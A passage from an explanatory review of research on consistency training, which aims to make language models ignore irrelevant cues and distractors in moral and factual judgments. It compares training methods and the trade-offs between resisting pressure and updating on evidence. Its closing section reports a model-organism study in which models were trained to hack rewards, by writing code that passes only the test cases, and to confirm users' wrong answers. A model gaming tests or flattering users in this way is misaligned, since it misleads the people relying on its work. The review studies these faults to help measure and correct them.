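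RMCT generalized best to new cues on both models, but much of its lead on Gemma came from a preference for the letter D. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist any cue that names A, B or C. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the original model's letter preferences to match those of the trained model and measured how often the adjusted model followed cues. Compared with this baseline, the RMCT model followed new cues 19 points less often, close to the 16-point reduction from BCT. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

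Moral verdicts are even more prone to this artefact because they have only two or three possible answers. If training makes a model more likely to answer "wrong", it will seem to resist every distractor that pushes towards "acceptable". The developer can apply the same correction by adding a constant to the original model's log-odds until it answers "wrong" to clean prompts as often as the trained model does, then counting how many of the adjusted model's verdicts distractors still flip. The results show that training has reduced sensitivity only if distractors flip fewer of the trained model's verdicts.

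Reading verdicts from the first token can also give wrong results. Llama often wrote "(B)" where the scoring expected "B", and before Gupta and colleagues corrected this, the two ways of scoring disagreed on almost 20% of prompts for one trained model. The error made BCT appear to increase how often Llama followed new cues. A developer who reads probabilities should check a sample against the model's written answers.

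### New wordings and new positions

Gupta and colleagues also varied the cue's position, testing six wordings on 400 questions in four places: before the question, before the options, after the options, and at the end of the prompt. Here is the share of the wrong cue's influence that each method removed at the two extremes.

| Training | Gemma, before the question | Gemma, end | Llama, before the question | Llama, end |
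|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95% | 18% | 72% | −21% |
| ACT | 92% | 9% | 92% | 7% |
| Attention matching | 91% | 2% | 92% | 5% |
| RMCT | 92% | 38% | 97% | 62% |

Every method worked well when the cue came before the question, as it always had in training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching had almost no effect, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue than before training. RMCT on Llama gave the best result. The 38% for RMCT on Gemma mostly reflects the model's tendency to answer D, and a stricter count lowers it to 10%.

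Wording mattered far less than position. Three of the six wordings were new, and when they came before the options, most methods reduced their effect about as much as that of the familiar ones. So the training data, with fifty-odd phrasings in a single position, was enough to cover new phrasings but not new positions.

Cues near the end of a prompt are also stronger to begin with, but that doesn't explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that had similar effects on the original model, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the influence of cues placed before the options and 17% of the influence of cues placed after them.

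Moral training data built from Shaw and colleagues' experiments would have this problem, because their anecdotes always come before the moral question. In one dataset, the anecdote comes immediately before the situation. In the other two, it is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. But people who ask for advice often tell the story first and then add that they slept badly or that their sister thinks they did nothing wrong.

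### Correct cues and the mechanism that carries them

Users sometimes suggest the right answer. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then added a cue for either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training with ACT, Gemma followed the correct cue 66% of the time and the wrong one 58% of the time. After training, it followed them 9% and 4% of the time. Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones with all four methods on both models.

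The researchers had decided to call training selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. Averaged over all positions, correct cues lost more influence than wrong ones. This isn't very surprising, because a model can minimise any of the four training losses by ignoring the cue, and 80% of the cues in training were wrong. Earlier tests of these methods had used only wrong cues, so they couldn't show that correct cues lost influence too.

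This result is partly good for moral verdicts, because a model should ignore a bystander's opinion even when the bystander is right. But the model may also wrongly discount the junior's remark that he was happy with the arrangement.

Training also left the mechanism behind cue-following in place. Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few attention heads, the parts that make up each layer's attention, that carry a cue's influence to the answer even before fine-tuning. To test whether training had disabled them, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from the clean prompt in cases where cues still caused errors. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, about the same share as in the original models. Replacing the outputs of random heads corrected at most 12%.

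They then copied the trained attention weights into the original model a few layers at a time. For ACT and attention matching, copying the layers before these heads reproduced most of the improvement, and copying the layers after them reproduced almost none. Training seems to have reduced how much of the cue reaches the heads. That would explain the weak transfer, because nothing later in the model blocks a new cue that gets through the earlier layers. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where this part of the work used only one training run per method. This technique couldn't be used to test RMCT.

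### Changing what the model trains on

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix these faults with several changes to BCT's training data. The most successful was to put each training cue in one of the four positions at random. For cues at the end of the prompt, the share of influence removed rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. New cue types also had less effect, but they sit in various positions, so some of that gain may come from better handling of position. However, training became only about half as effective on Llama for cues before the question, and Gemma's accuracy on clean questions fell to 37%, compared with 41% after ordinary BCT and 45% before any training.

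Another variant kept every cue at the front but calculated the loss only on the model's answer. Their ordinary BCT, like the original GPT-3.5 experiment, also trained the model to predict the text of the prompt, and since the answer was a single letter, most of the training went into reproducing questions. The answer-only version also used a higher learning rate and dropped the general instructions. On Gemma, it removed 85% of the influence of a cue at the end of the prompt and lowered the rate of following new cues to 19%. Some of the dependence on position therefore probably comes from details of the training setup, and the developer should try this version before she concludes that BCT can't generalise.

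Neither change made the training selective. Two further variants aimed at that directly by taking into account whether the cue was right. One of them treats the cue as evidence from someone who is right with probability r. If the model gives option B a probability of p without the cue, the cue names B, and there are K options, the target probability of B is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(K − 1)].

With four options and r at 0.8, a model that gives B a probability of 0.25 should raise it to 0.80, while a model that gives it 0.04 should raise it only to 0.33. A model trained this way should follow suggestions when it is unsure and resist them when it is confident. The other variant used the answer key to keep the model's clean answer when it was right, replace it with the correct answer when only the cue was right, and drop the question when both were wrong.

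Both variants weakened the training's effect, and wrong cues regained influence along with correct ones. In the answer-key version on Gemma, correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning may do better on new distractors. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), Gupta and colleagues trained models on questions that came with a claim that most people favour a certain answer. The claim was equally likely to support a right or a wrong answer, and the reward penalised following a wrong claim but gave nothing extra for agreeing with a right one. The trained models also became more resistant to appeals to authority and to distracting text, which training did not include, and Gupta and colleagues report that the models kept their performance when the cue pointed to the right answer. The method needs an answer key, so a developer working on moral cases would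 have to use raters' verdicts and keep to cases where the raters largely agree.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same clean answers with no cues in the prompts. On Gemma, this alone achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more often, and the rate for new cues rose from 42.1% to 54.5%. BCT left that rate at 42.1%, which is no improvement over the original model but 12 points lower than the control. Quite possibly, the fine-tuning made Llama more suggestible and the cues in BCT's training data offset this.

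### After more fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, for example to make it better at following instructions. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of this by fine-tuning the trained models on 2,000 ordinary examples that had nothing to do with cues. The trained cue regained influence in every model. For Llama trained with RMCT, the rate of following the cue rose from 4% to 19%. Across the four methods, Gemma lost 19% to 45% of its improvement and Llama lost 29% to 67%.

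But the same fine-tuning also made the original models, which had no consistency training, more suggestible. Llama went from 56% to 70%. After subtracting this rise, the researchers found no clear sign that consistency training wears off. The developer should still repeat her whole test after every later round of fine-tuning, since what matters to users is how suggestible the final model is.

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and only 14 of the 27 scored predictions were correct, which shows how hard the behaviour of these methods is to predict. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. The ranking of the four methods is also uncertain. When the researchers ran RMCT with its inventors' settings, it reduced cue-following, but by much less than the inventors had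 found. The findings that all four methods share, on correct cues and on the surviving mechanism, deserve more trust, but it is unknown whether they hold for larger models or for moral verdicts.

### Training on moral dilemmas

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came closest to testing unseen distractors on moral questions, although they trained a model to argue well, not to ignore distractors. They took 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program had confirmed that in each dilemma a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints, such as Kant's or the utilitarians'. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and training rewarded the answers that won.

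The researchers tested the trained model on other kinds of moral questions. The table includes two versions of the untrained model, each prompted with four worked examples that were either picked at random or chosen to show the desired behaviour.

| Measure | Untrained | Random examples | Chosen examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
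| Sides with both narrators of a conflict | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| Clear cases called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 103 | 32 | 3 |

Training more than halved the flips, but the model remained about as sycophantic as before and accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. The model itself scored how often it accepted the framing. A larger model, which used a much lower threshold, also found a rise, from 54.3% to 58.6%. On a test of identifying a fable's moral, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

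Training made the model less sensitive to option order in moral dilemmas but more sensitive to it in a different task. When the model judged which of two arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who tested only moral dilemmas would have missed this increase.

The model had mostly learned a style. Its answers used "must" and "should" much more and "because" and "although" less, and the share of hedged replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. A more decisive model can flip less often without being less sensitive to order. Suppose a model favours one action with a probability of 79% when that action comes first and 43% when it comes second, so its verdict flips. If training makes the model more decisive but the order still shifts the log-odds by the same amount, the probabilities might become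 94% and 77%, and the verdict would no longer flip. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues counted verdicts and didn't compare probabilities, so their results can't rule this out.

The random examples also suggest that stability under reordering is easy to get and is weak evidence about the rest of a model's moral judgment. They had no particular connection to option order, yet they reduced flips by more than training did, while making the model accept the user's framing in four posts out of five.

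The researchers also trained one version on machine-written dilemmas and another with a reward that shaped the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Both reduced flips as much as the main version did, but were about 4 points more sycophantic. The researchers trained a single small model once for each version, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. The study also can't show how BCT or RMCT would perform on the same dilemmas, because none of its rewards compared verdicts across variants of a case.

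### Learning a surface pattern

Training may produce stability in one place and not in another because a model learns whatever is sufficient for its training examples, which can be much simpler than what the developer intended. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, using stereotypes, which are related to moral judgment but don't involve verdicts on acts. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the model must say who lacks empathy, choosing from Mark, Margaret, and "not answerable". The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

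The researchers fine-tuned small models on short texts with three parts: a situation, a statement that a stereotype exists, and an action, such as treating men and women equally. Then they removed the parts one at a time. Removing the statement gave results as good or better in nine out of ten comparisons, although it should have been the most useful part if the models were learning to recognise stereotypes. Removing the action made results much worse than removing the statement did. Replacing the statement with a fuller explanation of where the stereotype came from usually made results worse too. On questions about gender, it left the smallest model with 70% accuracy, down from 84% before any training.

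The models also had trouble identifying the stereotypes they avoided. When a three-billion-parameter model answered correctly, it correctly identified whether the text stereotyped a given group only about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. Training it to give better answers made it worse at this for three of the five kinds of stereotype.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow patterns. Yet the larger of their two main models also improved on three kinds of stereotype that weren't in its training data. This would usually count as successful generalisation, but the model may only have learned to answer "not answerable" more often. That answer is always right when a text gives no evidence about either person, so giving it more often would improve results on every kind of stereotype. Good results on a new family of distractors therefore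 don't rule out reliance on a shallow pattern if the same simple rule works for every family.

A model trained on thousands of prompts in which "Later" joins the anecdote to the case, as in one of Shaw and colleagues' datasets, might learn to skip everything before that word. It would then ignore anecdotes about smells, drills and delayed trains equally well, and would pass the leave-one-family-out test for every family. The developer can catch this by removing the word, moving the anecdote to the end, or writing a prompt in which the text before "Later" affects the judgment, such as "The junior asked his colleague to present the report. Later, the colleague presented it as his own."

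## Checking that the model still responds to facts that matter

A model that skips everything before the word "Later" ignores every distractor placed there, but it also misses the junior's request. Consistency training can produce such a model because the loss for a counterfactual pair doesn't include what the developer knows, which is that the sentence about the bins is irrelevant and the request is not. The loss falls when the sentence about the bins has less influence on the verdict, and it falls just as far if the model gives less weight to every added sentence.

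A model can ignore distractors and still respond to relevant facts. The strong models that Tennant and colleagues tested hardly reacted to small talk but changed their advice when they learned a relevant new fact. Training on distractors alone risks teaching a model to ignore relevant facts too, so a developer has to measure how that training affects the model's response to them.

### Measuring both effects

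Suppose she trains the model from the running example and gets these made-up results.

| Prompt | P("wrong") before training | P("wrong") after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With the bins | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| With the junior's request | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bins now shift the verdict by 0.03 instead of 0.12, a loss of 75%. The request shifts it by 0.30 instead of 0.55, a loss of 45%. The model now condemns the colleague half the time for doing what the junior asked, up from a quarter of the time, and measuring only the bins would miss this change. Under the standard that Gupta and colleagues set for cues, the percentage loss for the request should be at most half that for the bins. This training fails because 45% is more than half of 75%.

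Training brings the verdict 9 points closer to where it should be when the prompt mentions bins, which are irrelevant, but moves it 25 points further away when the prompt mentions a request, which is relevant. Distractors would have to be about 2.8 times as common in users' prompts as relevant facts for the developer to break even. They may well be less common than that, since people often add a detail to a story because it matters.

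She should also compare the shifts in log-odds, because probabilities can make training look selective when it isn't. Suppose training only makes the model harsher, by adding 1 to the log-odds of "wrong" on every prompt. The three original probabilities become 0.92, 0.97 and 0.48. Measured in probability, the effect of the bins shrinks by 56% and that of the request by only 20%, although neither changes in log-odds. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) distinguishes between a model's threshold for endorsing someone and its ability to tell people who are at fault from people who aren't. In that paper, training a model to satisfy users with empathetic replies shifted the threshold and left the ability intact. In the running example, the effect of the bins fell by 81% in log-odds and that of the request by 44%, so training did weaken both.

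The developer can repeat these measurements at several values of λ, the weight on the invariance penalty, and plot the results with the remaining share of the bins' effect on the horizontal axis and the remaining share of the request's effect on the vertical axis. The untrained model is at the top right, a model that always answers "wrong" is at the bottom left, and the best possible result is at the top left. A method that discounts all added text equally moves the model down the diagonal toward the bottom left. The training above ends at 0.25 across and 0.55 up, which is above the diagonal but far from the top left.

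In this made-up series, the row where λ is 1 shows the results of that training. The combined error is the remaining shift caused by the bins plus the lost part of the shift caused by the request. The last column multiplies the shift caused by the bins by five before adding the two.

| λ | Shift from the bins | Shift from the request | Cost if both are equally common | Cost if distractors are five times as common |
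|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The best λ is 0.1 if the two kinds of text are equally common and 0.3 if distractors are five times as common. If she doesn't know how common they are, she can set a limit in advance, such as keeping at least 90% of the request's effect, and use the largest λ that meets it, which is 0.1 here. Both methods assume that the original model responded to the request by the right amount. If it didn't, she should measure the distance from the raters' split instead.

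### Training against pressure can stop a model from updating

The best evidence that such losses happen comes from factual questions. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a question and then sent it a second message. If the first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the message contained a reference note supporting the right one. They then trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, using preference training, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one.

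These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself when the user claims the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure trivia | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematics problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The model became much better at resisting pressure on all four sets. On two of them it also became much less likely to update on evidence, while on trivia it improved at both resisting pressure and updating. Two other models also yielded to pressure less often. Across these three models, at least one measure of updating fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, though some drops were only a point or two. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, yielded to pressure more often after training.

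Training on both kinds of example at once helped, but in 7 of 16 comparisons the two abilities still didn't improve together. Adding relevant-change pairs to the training data is sensible, but the developer has to check whether it worked.

Even before training, all four models corrected themselves less often when the note appeared as the user's own claim, by 7 to 15 points on average. This is worrying for moral advice, because the user is usually the model's only source. For example, the user's account may be the only evidence that the junior asked his colleague to present the report, and training that makes the model give less weight to users' claims could make it discount that request as well.

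Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because the same parts of a model produce both behaviours. On the questions about misconceptions, they listed the 50 MLP neurons most involved in giving in and the 50 most involved in updating, and 32 to 45 appeared on both lists. The two kinds of message also changed the models' internal states in similar directions. But they measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity may come simply from adding a second message.

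Remedies that don't retrain the model have the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested instructions telling models not to be sycophantic, as well as direct changes to their internal states. Across open-weight models and remedies, the tendency to follow a user's wrong claim and the tendency to update on information in the prompt correlated at 0.90. Part of that correlation presumably reflects differences between models, since a suggestible model will follow both good and bad information.

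*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers, because even an uninformative challenge can lead it to correct itself if it has room to reason. Developers should therefore test with replies as long as the ones their users will get.

A prompt can also contain both pressure and evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) includes prompts in which the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer supported by the evidence are all different, so the final answer shows whether the model kept its answer, followed the user or followed the evidence. This doesn't work with only two moral verdicts, because at least two of the three answers must match. If the model first answers "wrong", the user says "wrong" and the junior's request supports "acceptable", a final answer of "wrong" could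 come from stubbornness or sycophancy. To tell them apart, the developer needs four versions of the case: the case alone, with the user's opinion, with the request, and with both.

### Rewarding acceptance as well as resistance

Some training methods reward a model for changing its answer when it should. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion, be receptive or be resistant. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies from the same turn. They dropped some examples in which the better reply resisted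 persuasion, so that examples in which it accepted persuasion were equally common.

They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. The table shows how often two Llama models ended up with the correct answer after a partner argued for a wrong or right one.

| Training | 8B, partner wrong | 8B, partner right | 70B, partner wrong | 70B, partner right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
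| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training two models only to resist wrong answers cut their acceptance of correct answers by 40 and 48 points, while balanced training made both models better at resisting and at accepting. But a third model, Mistral 7B, resisted wrong answers less often after balanced training (53% of the time) than after resist-only training (65%).

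The resist-only 70B model also shows that a stability score can be misleading. When a user asked whether it was sure, its accuracy fell by 0.4 points, compared with 33 points for the untrained model. But its accuracy before the challenge was only 44%, compared with 73% for the untrained model, because some training runs produced models that refused to answer.

Balanced training may work less well on moral questions because the trained model accepts answers to which it already assigns high probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to its partner's. Accepting probable answers works for trivia, where they are often right. On moral questions, it would make the model more likely to accept considerations that fit its existing judgments, so a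 model that gave too little weight to consent would continue to do so.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive*, by Qian Wang and colleagues, balances the cues instead, so that the claim about what most people believe is right half the time. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 1.5 if the claim is wrong. The model loses 0.5 for following a wrong claim and 0.3 for rejecting a right one. It therefore earns less by always following the claim, or always opposing it, than by answering correctly.

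To test whether the balance mattered, the researchers also trained a model only on wrong claims. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept the answer it had given without the claim.

| Training | Claim is wrong | Claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Wrong claims only | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Half right, half wrong | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The model trained only on wrong claims had learned to go against the majority, so it often changed its answer when the majority agreed with it. Training on balanced data instead gave 4 points less resistance but avoided nearly all of that damage. This is a strong reason to avoid training sets like Han and colleagues', in which the user's suggestion is always wrong.

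In another test, experts endorsed the right answer, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points before the balanced training and by 12.7 points after it. The researchers conclude that the model learned to verify claims instead of rejecting them. That's a good outcome, but an odd one, because the method was meant to make the model's answers independent of such claims. An independent model would gain nothing from the endorsement. Perhaps the endorsement prompted the model to check an option it would otherwise have passed over.

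In a moral version of this design, a bystander's opinion would match the raters' verdict half the time, while facts such as the junior's request would still predict the verdict.

### How moral verdicts respond to context

The most direct evidence about moral verdicts comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took dilemmas from MoralChoice, which Shaw and colleagues also used, and kept those in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed the variations by hand. The dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas and 585 variations. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

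| Variation | What changes in the hostage case | Number in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing him could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 138 |
| Relational | The hostages are your family | 178 |

The researchers gave the dilemmas to 22 models and collected 60 answers for each version, spread over three question formats and both option orders. They measured the shift as the probability of breaking the rule in the variation minus the probability in the original dilemma. Nearly every model shifted towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 points. Averaged across all models, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect and the relational one the smallest. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones, so a model's strictness on the original dilemmas is a poor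 predictor of how steady it will be when the details change.

Letting the models reason first made little difference. GPT-5.1's shifts were 4 to 5 points without reasoning and 3 to 6 points with it. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning reduced the consequentialist shift from 17.5 to 11.6 points and barely changed the other two. But in Shaw and colleagues' test of the smaller Qwen3-4B, reasoning removed most of the effect of unpleasant anecdotes. If the comparison holds on the same model and cases, reasoning may be more selective than most of the training methods.

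Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift may come from extra text of any kind. The consequentialist variation adds about 10 words to a 36-word dilemma, and the emotional one adds about 12. The relational variation adds only one or two words, so length can't explain much of its effect.

They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of each. People shifted in the same direction as the models, by 8 points for the consequentialist variation, 11 for the emotional and 12 for the relational. The researchers note that people reacted most to relationships, while most models reacted most to consequences. The differences between the three human shifts are too small to support that ranking for people, since the 95% confidence intervals all start at about 4 or 5 points and end between 13 and 19. The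 participants were also mostly young and European, and were told to follow their gut feeling.

The survey's best-known result is that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without reacting to changes as they do. The reverse also happens. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched the majority view on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts tracked people's better than almost any other model's. A developer therefore can't infer one kind of agreement from the other, although the two tend to go together. Across the 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations with the human shifts has a correlation of about 0.6 with its agreement on the original dilemmas.

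The human data are also noisy. About 33 people judged each version of a dilemma, so the shift for a single dilemma has a typical chance error of 11 or 12 points, about as large as the average shift. Even a model that reacted exactly as people do would correlate only modestly with these data. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 correlations do.

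For a developer, the larger problem is that nobody has established which way these verdicts *should* move. People dispute whether family ties and vivid suffering are relevant, and the consequentialist variation often spells out benefits that the dilemma already implied. The survey measured whether the added words influence people, not whether people think the words should influence them. The annotators agreed about which action breaks a rule, but that doesn't settle whether the new detail should change the verdict. A developer can therefore use Contextual MoralChoice to measure how sensitive a model is, but not to determine whether training removed sensitivity that the model should have kept.

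### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, using activation steering. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each dilemma and of its variation, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had moved the model further towards breaking the rule. The result, s, is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for one kind of context. While the model reads and answers a prompt, they replace its state h at one middle layer with

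h + α × s,

rescaled to its original length. A negative α should weaken the influence of that kind of context and a positive one should strengthen it.

On 32 dilemmas not used to calculate s, the shifts rose steadily with α, by about 2.2 points per unit for the consequentialist variation, 2.6 for the emotional one and 1.7 for the relational one. The fitted lines reach zero at α values of about −4, −1 and −3.4, respectively. Below those values, steering reverses the effect. By the fitted line for the emotional variation, a vivid description of suffering would make the model about 10 points less likely to break the rule at an α of −5.

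These figures come from comparing steered variations with unsteered original dilemmas. A company can't steer that selectively with real users, because it doesn't know which prompts contain an emotional appeal. When Sauter and Schirmer steered the original dilemmas instead, the probability of breaking the rule rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of α, slightly more than in the variations. Steering every prompt would therefore leave the gap between the two versions almost unchanged. The method seems to control how readily the model breaks rules, much like the shifted threshold in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, rather than how much the context affects its judgments.

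Sauter and Schirmer report losses of 1 to 3 points on tests of general knowledge, everyday language and ethics. The ethics average understates the damage, because accuracy on two of the test's five parts stayed at about 50% at every setting and so couldn't show any. On the part about common-sense moral judgments, the model's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.6% when the researchers suppressed emotional context most strongly. At an α of −1, which should be enough to cancel the emotional shift, it was 69.4%.

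### Without an answer key

On factual questions, a developer can check for lost sensitivity by adding a cue that points to the right answer. Most moral questions have no answer key, and even if they did, a correct cue would be a poor test, because the model should ignore a bystander's opinion whether or not it is right. Gupta and colleagues found that correct cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones. For moral verdicts, that is less alarming than the loss of updating that Ma and colleagues found. The moral equivalent of the reference note in Ma and colleagues' work is a new fact about the case.

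We can test whether a model responds to new facts without knowing the correct verdict. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) studies conflicting sources by changing one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's choice shifts, without declaring any choice correct. It separately measures whether the model can identify the feature that matters. Moral cases need both measurements, because a model may identify the junior's request as relevant and still barely change its verdict.

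To learn which way the model's judgment should move, the developer can show raters the case with and without the request and ask whether the request should make the act seem better, worse or neither. She keeps the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, then checks whether the model's log-odds move the same way and how far. This yields more usable cases than asking raters for a verdict, because people who disagree about whether the colleague did anything wrong can still agree that the request makes the act less bad. Rao and colleagues' collection of contexts that make everyday actions more or less acceptable could provide many of the candidates.

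This substitute is limited because raters agree most readily about obvious facts. A model could keep responding to "the junior had asked him to" but stop responding to subtler signs of consent, such as a message saying that the junior hated presenting. So a good score on these pairs can't show that the model still responds to subtle facts, although a bad score is a clear warning. The developer should include facts that raters agree about but that a model couldn't detect from a keyword, and cases in which a request doesn't count as consent because it was made under threat.

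A researcher who also trains on pairs of cases that differ in a morally relevant fact should sort those facts into families, such as consent, threats, injuries and promises, as she does with the distractors. She should then test each family on a model that wasn't trained on it. Otherwise, the model may pass only because it has memorised words such as "asked".

Rewards based on judgment can produce selective behaviour in at least one neighbouring area. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), models had to refuse claims that went beyond their evidence. After one version of the training, a model refused flawed claims in all 40 ratings and rejected only 3 of 281 sound ones. Another of the four models compared refused flawed claims in only 5% of ratings and rejected 91% of sound ones. However, only five of the sound claims were new to the successful model, and the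 flaws were of well-known kinds, such as confusing correlation with cause, which people will find easier to agree on than what makes an act wrong.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on moral distractors and then tested it on pairs like these. The test wouldn't need many pairs. With 200, a fall from 90% to 75% in the share of pairs where the model's judgment moves in the agreed direction would be about four standard errors.

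## When the answer being made consistent is wrong

Consistency training copies the reference answer to every version of a case, so a mistaken answer to the clean prompt spreads to all of them. Suppose eight in ten raters condemn the colleague, but the model gives "wrong" a probability of only 0.20 on the clean prompt. If the bins shift the odds by as much as before, they raise the probability to 0.42. The smell is a bad reason to judge him more harshly, but it moves the verdict closer to the raters'. Successful training returns the probability to 0.20.

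Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often each version gets the right verdict. Here are made-up results for 100 cases that raters agree on.

| | Wrapped verdict right | Wrapped verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean verdict right | 66 | 12 |
| Clean verdict wrong | 7 | 15 |

The model gets 78 clean prompts and 73 wrapped ones right, and 19 verdicts flip. If training makes every wrapped verdict match the clean one, the model gains 12 right answers on the wrapped prompts and loses 7. If it instead gained 7 and lost 12, the flip rate would still fall from 19% to zero, but accuracy on the wrapped prompts would drop by 5 points.

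The verdict a model gives without irrelevant context is often wrong. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, asked nine models whether short claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. They used 550 claims, half of them labelled fair, and 26 variants of each with different pronouns or gender markers. The best model, Grok 4 Fast, averaged 76% correct, and the others averaged 53% to 69%. A developer who trained a model to match even Grok's verdicts would teach it the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

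A perfect invariance score doesn't show that a model's answers are right. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten recent models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They put each of the four questions to each model 50 times, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time. The victim's sex made no difference to these three models' answers, but the answers contradict each other, so at least one model is wrong.

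### Models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani tested what consistency training does to a model that already has a fault. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. They trained each of four faults into five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds per model, and into two models of 70 billion parameters, using one seed per model, for a total of 108 organisms. They then applied seven consistency methods and checked whether each fault became more or less common.

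| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | After training on risky financial advice, it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions | 115 of 160 (72%) |
| Reward hacking | It gets a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases | 111 of 175 (63%) |
| Spurious correlation | It rates a restaurant review as positive because the review mentions the ambiance | 86 of 173 (50%) |
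| Sycophancy | It confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem | 43 of 174 (25%) |

Consistency training therefore tended to suppress the first two faults and amplify sycophancy. It showed no overall tendency in either direction for spurious correlations. The sycophantic models had learned the fault from only about 20 examples, in which a user correctly gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too.

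Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. The other five produce answers from the faulty model and then fine-tune it on them:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures and has a separate model pick one.
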